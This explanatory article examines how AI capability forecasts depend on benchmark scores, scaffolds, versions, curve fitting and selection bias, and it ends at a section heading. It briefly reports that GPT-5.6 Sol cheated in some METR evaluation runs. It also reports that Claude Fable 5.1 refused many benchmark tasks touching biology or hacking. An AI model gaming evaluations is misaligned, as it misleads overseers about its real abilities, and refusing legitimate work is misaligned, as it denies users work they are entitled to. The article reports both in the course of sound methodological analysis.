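# Forecasting AI Capabilities from Benchmark Scores: The Limits of Leaderboards and Model Cards

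## What benchmark forecasts are and where their scores come from

A benchmark forecast is a prediction of the score that the best AI model will reach on a particular test by a particular date. A typical one concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a late 2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment under the post, the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, which would make the median forecast for 2026 about two problems.

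The institute runs its panel to give policy debates something more precise than general statements, and it chose this test because skill at hard programming is some indication of how far AI can help to build better AI. Government planners are another audience. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise US agencies and Congress to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to decide in advance which observable events would make them revise their plans. One event they propose is an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. They also concede that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts so far, partly because officials cannot learn from a probability alone what a given policy would change.

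Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect benchmarks to be central when regulators decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act, so forecast scores can help predict which future models will be classified that way. Researchers can also use trends in scores to detect a speed-up in AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), an index that combines many benchmarks does this well.

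Some of these forecasts rely on human judgment. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 143 people contributed to *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*. They predicted that the highest scores before September 2026 would be 91 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, and 87.4 on OSWorld Verified, a test of operating a computer. Other forecasters fit a curve to the best past scores and read off a date. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this with the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If the recent trend continues, AI agents will reach a time horizon of one work-week, at 50% success, around December 2026. The paper labels its dates "an extrapolation, not a forecast", but people who quote them tend to omit that caveat. People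 who forecast by judgment look at the same published scores, so errors in those scores affect their forecasts too.

### The basic terms

Eriksson and colleagues define a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that a research community uses to compare models. One current example, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a text terminal. Automatic tests check the result, and the score is the percentage of attempts that pass.

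A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such scores. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has 13 entries, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first at 83.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 second at 83.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes about its own model. In September 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It contains both measurements, including results on cybersecurity tests such as ExploitBench, and the company's judgment of its own product, including its verdict that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior is now "low rather than very low".

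The frontier score is the best published score up to a given date, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes as "the running maximum score across all models at each time point". On the Terminal-Bench table, GPT-5.5 set the frontier score of 83.4% with an entry dated 1 May 2026. Claude Fable 5's entry, dated 17 June, was 0.3 points lower, so the frontier score did not change. A forecaster who keeps only record-setting models would have no data point for Claude Fable 5.

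Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools and computing time. For tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, much of it goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, and 78.2% inside Terminus 2, a plain one from the Terminal-Bench team. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, scores lower in Google's own Gemini CLI (66.3%) than in Terminus 2 (74.4%). Because of such differences, Epoch AI explains, a Terminal-Bench score applies to a model and its scaffold together, not to the model alone. Elicitation can also be expensive. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

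### Who measures the scores

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes frontier scores as mostly self-reported by developers in model cards, technical reports and blog posts, with independent checks following weeks to months after release. Anyone who updates a forecast in the week of a launch therefore relies almost entirely on the developer's numbers.

Some leaderboards run the tests themselves. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran every evaluation in the table for version 2.1. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tests all models on a set of software-engineering tasks with the same scaffold, so that differences in scaffolding are not mistaken for differences between models. Other leaderboards collect results from elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI does both. It runs GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, with consistent settings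 and usually 16 times per model. For benchmarks that would cost too much to run, it takes scores from official leaderboards or primary sources, and it acknowledges that it knows less about how those scores were produced. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the scores Epoch AI collects for a single benchmark generally do not share a scaffold. Two scores in such a database can therefore differ because of the models or because of how they were tested.

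Other leaderboards rely on users' votes. On arena.ai, visitors compare the answers of two models and pick the one they prefer, and the site turns the wins and losses into a rating. There is no answer key and no fixed list of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes such a site as measuring perceived comparative usefulness while the mix of users' prompts keeps changing. The rating is also purely relative. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, whether both models are good or both are poor. Unlike a percentage on Terminal-Bench, an Elo rating has no ceiling at 100 and does not refer to definite tasks. Because it is relative, forecasting a model's rating depends on predicting its rivals' performance as much as its own.

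Studies of AI progress often combine these kinds of numbers. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares eight models from 2026 using figures from OpenAI's and Anthropic's launch material, the independent testers Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, and votes on arena.ai. Combining sources is reasonable, since no single one covers everything, but their scores for the same model can differ. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is 88.0, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Anthropic tested GPT-5.5 with another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and got about 81. The Terminal-Bench team's scores are 83.4 and 78.2, so the model has four scores on the same version of the benchmark, spread over almost ten points. OpenAI's figure for the successor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 88.8, less than a point above its figure for GPT-5.5.

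### What a score depends on

Costa puts these dependencies into one line, which in shortened notation reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

*Y* is the published score. It depends on:

- *m*, the model;
- *b*, the benchmark, and *v*, its version;
- *p*, the prompting or agent protocol, which includes the scaffold;
- *r*, the computing budget the model may use while it works;
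- *j*, the judge, meaning whatever person, program or rule decides whether an answer counts;
- *t*, the date of the measurement.

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly and which may have several dimensions. The function *h* converts that ability into a score on a given version of a given benchmark, and ε is noise. Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not estimate any of it from data. It is useful as a checklist. A forecaster who treats a rise in *Y* as a rise in θ has to assume that everything else on the list stayed constant, or correct for what changed.

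The benchmark version, *v*, often changes. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) replaced version 2.0 with version 2.1 after faults were found in 28 of its 89 tasks. One task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the automatic test expected Spark SQL, a different dialect, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Eight tasks gave at least one valid approach too little time or computing power to finish reliably. The data company Snorkel AI lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold of 58% before the repairs and 70.1% after them. That 12-point gain is far larger than the two or three points of noise that the leaderboard reports for a typical entry. Only *v* had changed, so a chart that joined the two versions without comment would make the repairs look like a jump in ability.

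The test date can affect a score even within one version. Nine of the faulty tasks depended on outside software that had changed since the team built the benchmark, so a model could fail a task it would have passed if tested earlier.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows most clearly how a score depends on the judge's rules. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses requests that touch on biology or hacking, and Vals AI let two older Claude models take over when it did. With their help, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 85.02%. When Vals AI instead counted every task on which a substitute had helped as a failure, the score fell to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, where substitutes had helped on 195 of 262 tasks, the same change lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%. Both rules are defensible, because the first measures the service a customer would get from this arrangement and the second measures Fable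 5.1 alone. A table with a single column for scores can show only one of the two results.

Budget and protocol tend to change together. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 88.8 to 91.9 in a mode that lets the model delegate parts of the work to copies of itself, which changes the scaffold and allows more computation per task. Limits on time and text length restrict computation. The Terminal-Bench team raised the time limit to eight hours for every task in version 4.0, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit the limits sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

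The same team now numbers its versions by how a change affects old results. New tasks, altered instructions or different computing limits raise the first digit, and everyone has to run the tests again. A fix to the judge raises the second digit, and the old answers only need to be graded again. Corrections to the documentation raise only the third digit, and old scores remain valid. This scheme puts something close to Costa's list into practice, but it helps forecasters only if the tables they use list the version number with each score.

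### Level, slope and shape

A wrong score does not always make a forecast wrong. The effect of a flaw in the data depends on whether it changes the trend's level (how high it lies), slope (how fast it rises) or shape (how it bends).

Suppose the best models truly score 40, 50 and 60 in three successive years, and a forecaster draws a straight line through the published scores to predict when the best models will reach 90.

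| Error in the published scores | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Points per year | Line reaches 90 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 | year 5 |
| Always 5 points too high | 45 | 55 | 65 | 10 | year 4.5 |
| Grows from 0 to 5 points | 40 | 52.5 | 65 | 12.5 | year 4 |
| 5 points too high in year 1 only | 40 | 55 | 60 | 10 | year 4.8 |

The constant error leaves the slope intact. It brings the date forward by half a year, and the forecast stays 5 points too high however far ahead the line runs. The growing error looks more harmless, because it is smaller in the first two years and no larger in the third. But it steepens the line, and the damage increases with distance: by year 5 the line stands at 102.5, which is 12.5 points too high and more than the test allows. (That impossible value is one reason why forecasters prefer S-shaped curves to straight lines.)

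If only the year 1 score has an error, the slope of the line is again correct and the date is only slightly off. But the scores appear to rise by 15 points and then by 5, which wrongly suggests that progress is slowing. A forecaster who fitted a parabola to the three points would find that it peaks at 60 in year 2 and never reaches 90.

Real errors are seldom this tidy. The repairs to Terminal-Bench raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 12.1 points and that of GPT-5.4, in Codex CLI, by only 1.3, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to about 7. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found that their ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. A stable ranking helps someone who wants to pick the best model, but a trend depends on the distances between scores, which can change even when the order stays the same.

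Costa offers a simple way to test for this when the same models have taken both the old and the new version of a benchmark:

$$g(Y_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(Y_{\text{old}}) + \epsilon$$

Here *g* is the analyst's chosen scale for scores, α is a fixed shift and ϵ is noise. If β is 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount. If β is 1.2, it also widens the gaps between scores by a fifth, which makes a straight-line trend a fifth steeper.

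Whether an error only shifts the trend or also distorts it depends on *g*, so the answer can differ between scales. Forecasters often convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which spreads out scores near the ceiling. An error that raises a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to its log-odds, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, almost four times as much. An error that raises every score by the same number of percentage points therefore makes the upper part of the trend steeper in log-odds.

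## How a curve is fitted to the best scores

Log-odds also supply the standard curve for benchmark forecasts. Suppose the log-odds of the best score, or its logit for short, rise by the same amount every year. The score itself then follows a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = ax + b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p = \sigma(ax+b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

Here *p* is the score as a fraction, *x* is the date, *a* is the yearly rise in logits, and *b* places the curve in time. The function σ turns logits back into a fraction. The curve climbs slowly from 0, is steepest at 50% and levels off below 100%. The values of *a* and *b* determine the whole curve.

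### A fit by hand

Suppose the best model scored 20% in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. The logit of 20% is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 and the logit of 50% is 0, so the line rises by 1.386 logits a year. In January 2027 it reaches 1.386, which converts back to 80%. A score of 90% has a logit of ln 9 = 2.197. The line reaches that value 2.197/1.386 = 1.585 years after January 2026, in about August 2027.

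Moving either score by five percentage points changes the forecast as follows:

| Score in January 2025 | Score in January 2026 | Logits per year | Forecast for January 2027 | Curve reaches 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1.386 | 80% | August 2027 |
| 20% | 55% | 1.587 | 86% | April 2027 |
| 20% | 45% | 1.186 | 73% | January 2028 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.099 | 75% | January 2028 |
| 15% | 50% | 1.735 | 85% | April 2027 |

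GPT-5.5's Terminal-Bench scores in its two scaffolds differ by about five points, and a change of that size moves the forecast date here by four or five months. An inflated recent score brings the date forward, while an inflated early score delays it by making later progress look smaller. Because the waiting time is calculated by dividing by the slope, flattening the slope delays the date more than steepening it by the same amount brings the date forward.

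The calculation also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If faulty answer keys cap the test at 95%, the forecaster should divide every score by 0.95 before taking logits. This correction matters more near the top of the curve than in the middle. It lowers the forecast for January 2027 only from 80% to 78%, but it moves the predicted date for reaching 90% from August to December 2027.

### From many models to one curve

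Real data contain dozens of models, most of them well behind the best model at the time. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast from such data.

All six begin by keeping only the frontier models, which are those that no earlier model outscored. A curve fitted to their scores is called a frontier fit, and it describes the best available model instead of the average one. Pimpale and colleagues fit the frontier because the best model determines what people can automate at a given time, and because new risks are most likely to appear there first.

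The horizontal axis can show either a model's release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). When the axis shows computing power, a model stays in the data if no model trained with less of it scored higher. Raw FLOP counts can mislead because developers often train a small model on more data than would be efficient, to make it cheaper to run. The study therefore converts each count into the smallest amount of computation that would have produced an equally good model.

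The one-step method fits the logistic curve from above directly to the frontier scores. The two-step method goes through an intermediate measure of general ability, *z*:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

The first equation is a straight line from date (or computing power) to ability, fitted to frontier models only. The second is a logistic curve from ability to the benchmark score *y*, fitted to all models, on the assumption that a given level of ability earns the same score whether or not the model set a record. Substituting one equation into the other gives

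$$y = \sigma\big(ec\,x + (ed + f)\big)$$

which is again a logistic curve in *x*. The detour leaves the shape of the forecast unchanged. What it changes is the evidence behind the slope, since weak models now help to determine *e*, and the line from date to ability can draw on models that never took the target benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues try two versions of *z*. One is the first principal component, or PC-1, a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks:

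$$z = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_n y_n$$

A standard procedure keeps the overall scale of the weights fixed and chooses them so that *z* varies as much as possible across models. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together therefore contribute the most to *z*. Ruan and colleagues (2024), who introduced this use of the measure, found that PC-1 accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. The other version is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now at arena.ai.

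PC-1 stops rising once models have reached the maximum score on every benchmark in it. Elo ratings are relative, so Pimpale and colleagues advise reading an Elo forecast as an estimate of how well a model would do if it had a certain rating among the models of early 2025. PC-1 and Elo agree only in part, with one explaining 74% of the variance in the other across models.

### What the backtest showed

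A backtest fits a forecasting method to older data and checks its predictions against newer data that the researcher already has. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six benchmarks, ranging from tests of following instructions to graduate-level science questions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. When they predicted a benchmark from PC-1, they left that benchmark out of PC-1 so that the scores being predicted were not part of the input.

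The errors below are root-mean-square errors for frontier models, on a scale where 0.1 equals ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (one step) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The release date did best when combined with an intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects two trends, better algorithms and bigger training runs. But it works only at the frontier. When they predicted the scores of all models, strong and weak, the date was the worst of four predictors, with an error of 0.146 against 0.068 for PC-1, probably because developers release small models all the time.

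PC-1 performed best in the backtest, but the study's forecasts use the Arena rating because almost all publicly available frontier models have one. Computing PC-1 requires every model's scores on the same set of benchmarks, which some frontier models lack. The study could not use training computation either, because most leading developers no longer disclose it. The Arena rating was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than PC-1 in the backtest, and any bias in the ratings affects the forecasts.

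A difference of 1.3 points is small for a test of this size. Few of the 38 models were frontier models, and some of the test periods covered only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods, although their forecasts run a year or more ahead. The leaderboard covers only models with downloadable weights, so the backtest left out the leading commercial models.

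Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the highest-rated model in the data, scores 1% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B scores 38%. A grading failure is a more likely cause than a collapse in ability. A frontier fit would exclude the 1% score because it sets no record, but the logistic curve in the second step is fitted to every model.

### Few points, wide intervals

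To make their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on two agent benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs) and Cybench (hacking tasks). Their "low-elicitation" forecast used results from the same simple scaffold for every model. Their "high-elicitation" forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where nearly every entry has a different scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was 54%, and the high-elicitation forecast was 87%. The low-elicitation forecast had scores reaching 90% in January 2028, compared with March 2026 for high elicitation.

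In the second step, the rating also predicts the score less closely than a smooth curve suggests. In the low-elicitation data, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same Arena rating (1285 and 1284), but they score 21% and 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, so no smooth curve from rating to score can pass near both.

Choosing only the best models creates a larger difficulty because it discards most of the data. Of the 17 models, 14 have an Arena rating, and only seven of those set a record when they appeared. An ordinary straight line fitted to these seven rises by about 77 rating points a year. GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared 20 months before the other six, which all appeared within 14 months of each other. Without it, the line rises by 67 points a year, so one old model accounts for about an eighth of the slope.

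To find out how much such accidents matter, Pimpale and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew a random sample from the existing data points, allowing repeats, then refitted the curves and recorded the predicted date. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the dates as the interval. For a 90% score on SWE-Bench Verified with high elicitation, the interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For a 90% score on Cybench, it ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

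RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts, had the widest interval. The best guess for reaching 1 was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Only eight models had scores, all from a period of about 13 months, and the best score was 0.51, so the forecast had to extend the curve to almost twice that score. The curve's upper limit was also uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 1.67, based on an estimate by RE-Bench's developers of the best achievable result.

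The interval extends much further into the future than towards the present, for the same reason the shifts in the hand-worked table were lopsided. A resample that halves the slope doubles the wait, while one that raises the slope by half shortens the wait by only a third.

Bootstrapping measures how much a forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data. It assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the future will resemble the past. Pimpale and colleagues doubted the second assumption, because almost all the models in their data came from a period when progress depended mainly on larger training runs. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could also improve by reasoning at length before answering, so the researchers warned that progress might be faster than they predicted.

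### The method of *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, uses the simplest of these methods, which predicts scores directly from dates. Epoch AI chose benchmarks relevant to a field of research, such as SWE-bench for software engineering, and collected results from leaderboards and the announcements of notable models. It kept the scores that were plausibly the best when they appeared, then rescaled them so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect score. On a test with four answer choices, for example, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/75 = 0.2. Epoch AI then fitted a logistic curve to these points and extended it to 2030 to produce the forecast.

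Forecasting scores directly from dates had an error of 0.125 in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, 50% higher than forecasting them through PC-1. Epoch AI defends the direct method as an established baseline that works particularly well once scores have reached the middle of the range. The method leaves out computing power, data quality and everything else that might explain the trend. Epoch AI draws bands meant to hold 90% of future scores, but notes that these reflect only the scatter around the curve and the uncertainty in *a* and *b*, so the real uncertainty is larger.

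Epoch AI also identifies problems in the data. Some developers publish a score long before they release the model, which makes the date ambiguous, and some give few details about elicitation or grading. Errors in the answer keys can make a perfect score impossible. Epoch AI expects these errors to matter little, because most of its data points lie below any ceiling they create. That is a fair argument about the fit, but the example with a 95% cap showed that the date when a curve reaches 90% can still move by months.

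Another concern is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI replies that developers also did this with older benchmarks, and that real ability still rose along with the scores. This argument holds if the amount of tuning stays roughly constant, but it is weaker if tuning increases and steepens the trend.

The method also works only once scores have started to rise. Epoch AI says it cannot predict when models will begin to succeed at tasks on which they have not yet made progress. Its example in 2025 was autonomously proving a substantive new theorem, which AI models have since done. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI presents its extrapolations as a minimum of what AI will be able to do and declines to use them to predict a date for general intelligence.

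### Exponential or S-curve

Percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, so almost everyone fits an S-curve to them. METR's time horizon has no obvious upper limit, and forecasters disagree about which curve to fit to it.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve as well, but over task length instead of time. If *t* is the time a task takes skilled people and *h* is a model's 50% time horizon, the model's chance of success *p* follows

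$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. METR then plots log *h* against release date and finds a nearly straight line, so *h* grows exponentially. By the same equation, if log *h* rises in a straight line, so do the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length. An exponential time horizon can therefore describe the same progress as an S-shaped (logistic) score on a fixed set of tasks. The dispute is about whether the horizon will level off.

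Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that a plateau fits the data about as well. They took METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where *d* is the release date and γ is a ceiling that the fit has to estimate. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, came out at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

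Ge and colleagues admit that those two errors are less comparable than they look. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they measured its error on the same 15 models they had fitted it to. They also minimized errors in *h*, while METR minimizes errors in log *h*. A 10% miss counts the same for every model in METR's fit, but in Ge and colleagues' fit, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as one on a 4-minute horizon. Where their curve bends therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

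METR uses an exponential curve in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because it fits models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. When the data cover only that part, tiny differences in them produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

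On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the fraction *h*/γ, the current horizon divided by the ceiling. If the ceiling were ten times the latest horizon, growth would have slowed by only 10%, stretching a doubling time of 196 days to 218. That is within METR's confidence interval for the long-run doubling time, which runs from 162 to 223 days. Growth could therefore be heading for a plateau at ten times the current level without a detectable slowdown in the data. The blog post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion with a different statistical model, in which four curve shapes, including one that saturates, fit the data equally well but give different forecasts.

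Since the data leave the question open, Ge and colleagues also offer a theory. In their second model, a language model's ability is the product of its basic skill and a boost from trained reasoning, and each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimate that basic skill passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. They prove that a product of such staggered curves keeps growing fast until the last one levels off. On this account, extending the exponential assumes that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will arrive in time. Both sides agree that no growth lasts forever, but a forecast depends on when it slows. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), which takes the opposing side, calls the point that growth must end "technically true".

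### What later measurements show

Results from newer models contradict the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July 2025, so a curve that passes near both and has its inflection point in June must level off around 200 minutes. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, in December 2025 and estimated it at 289 minutes, although the interval was wide enough to include 200.

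Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the 200-minute ceiling a few months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end is well above the ceiling, and it remains just above after adjusting for METR's newer task set, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder.

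The two-factor model is harder to test because its projections matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then the measurements had become very uncertain. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls its estimates above that length unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to a July 2026 eWeek article, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which would fit a plateau, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which would fit an explosion.

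METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. So the plateau that the two-factor model predicted for the near future has not appeared in work that a computer can check, although no data could rule out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

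The slope of the trend has been more robust than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which would affect the slope.

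The shape of the curve depends on the unit of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on METR's chart. Difficulty also may not keep rising steadily with length among tasks longer than those in the current set, so a bend in a future chart could come from the tasks instead of the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, and they point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

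Forecasters who accept that the trend is exponential still have to choose where to start the fit, and this choice greatly changes the forecast. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes in that version. Reaching a working month of 160 hours would take almost five more doublings, which means 32 months at the first rate, 21 at the second and 14 at the third. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older task set, it was 165 days since 2023 instead of 131. The newer set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which together made the fitted line steeper.

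## What happens when only the best scores are kept

A frontier fit uses only models that set a record when they appeared. Some of these models were clearly better than anything before them, while others were about as good as their rivals and had some luck with the questions. A forecaster who keeps only the top score keeps that luck too, so the top model on a noisy benchmark is usually not quite as good as its score suggests. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder often overestimated the prize the most.

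### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good variants of a model. Each score misses the true value by a random error with standard deviation *s*, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the *N* scores is more likely to be too high, because variants with bad luck rarely win. Its expected value is

$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + m_N\, s$$

where μ is the true score that all the variants share and *m_N* is the average of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. Much of the error on a benchmark comes from which tasks happen to be in it. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool, a model that can solve 80% of the pool gets a score on 500 tasks with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

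| Variants tested (*N*) | *m_N* | Points of luck if all are equally good | Points of luck if real abilities vary as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The last column covers variants that differ in real ability, with standard deviation *u*. Their scores then spread more widely, and the best one stands further above the average variant, but part of its lead is real:

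$$\text{luck} = \frac{m_N\, s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+u^2}}, \qquad \text{real advantage} = \frac{m_N\, u^2}{\sqrt{s^2+u^2}}$$

When *u* equals *s*, the best of ten variants scores 3.9 points above the average one, and half of that is luck. When *u* is twice *s*, the best variant scores 6.2 points above the average, and only 1.2 of those points are luck.

The table also assumes that each variant's luck is independent. Variants tested on the same 500 tasks share some of their luck, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores without giving any of them an edge. If the errors of equally good variants have correlation ρ, the expected gain from picking the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the gain for ten variants from 2.8 points to 1.9.

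*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models on a 500-task test to show how the gap between their true abilities affects the winning score. When the true abilities were 50% and 50.5%, the winning score averaged 1.2 points above the winner's true ability, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When they were 50% and 60%, the expected inflation was less than a hundredth of a point.

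They also estimated the inflation on 14 real benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models on each draw. They compared the winner's score on each draw with its score on all 500 tasks, and scaled the average excess to the size of the full test to estimate the inflation.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Top score after correction |
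|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 |

The corrections are largest for short tests on which several top models have close scores. Tau2 Telecom is also short, but one model leads it clearly, so luck had little effect on which model came first. As a check, Xu and colleagues picked each benchmark's winner on half of its tasks and scored it on the other half. The average gap between the two halves was 2.4 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.7.

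These estimates account only for luck in the choice of tasks, and only among the entries a leaderboard shows. If a developer privately tests ten variants and submits the best one, the leaderboard shows that variant's score but not the other nine.

### When the bias bends a trend

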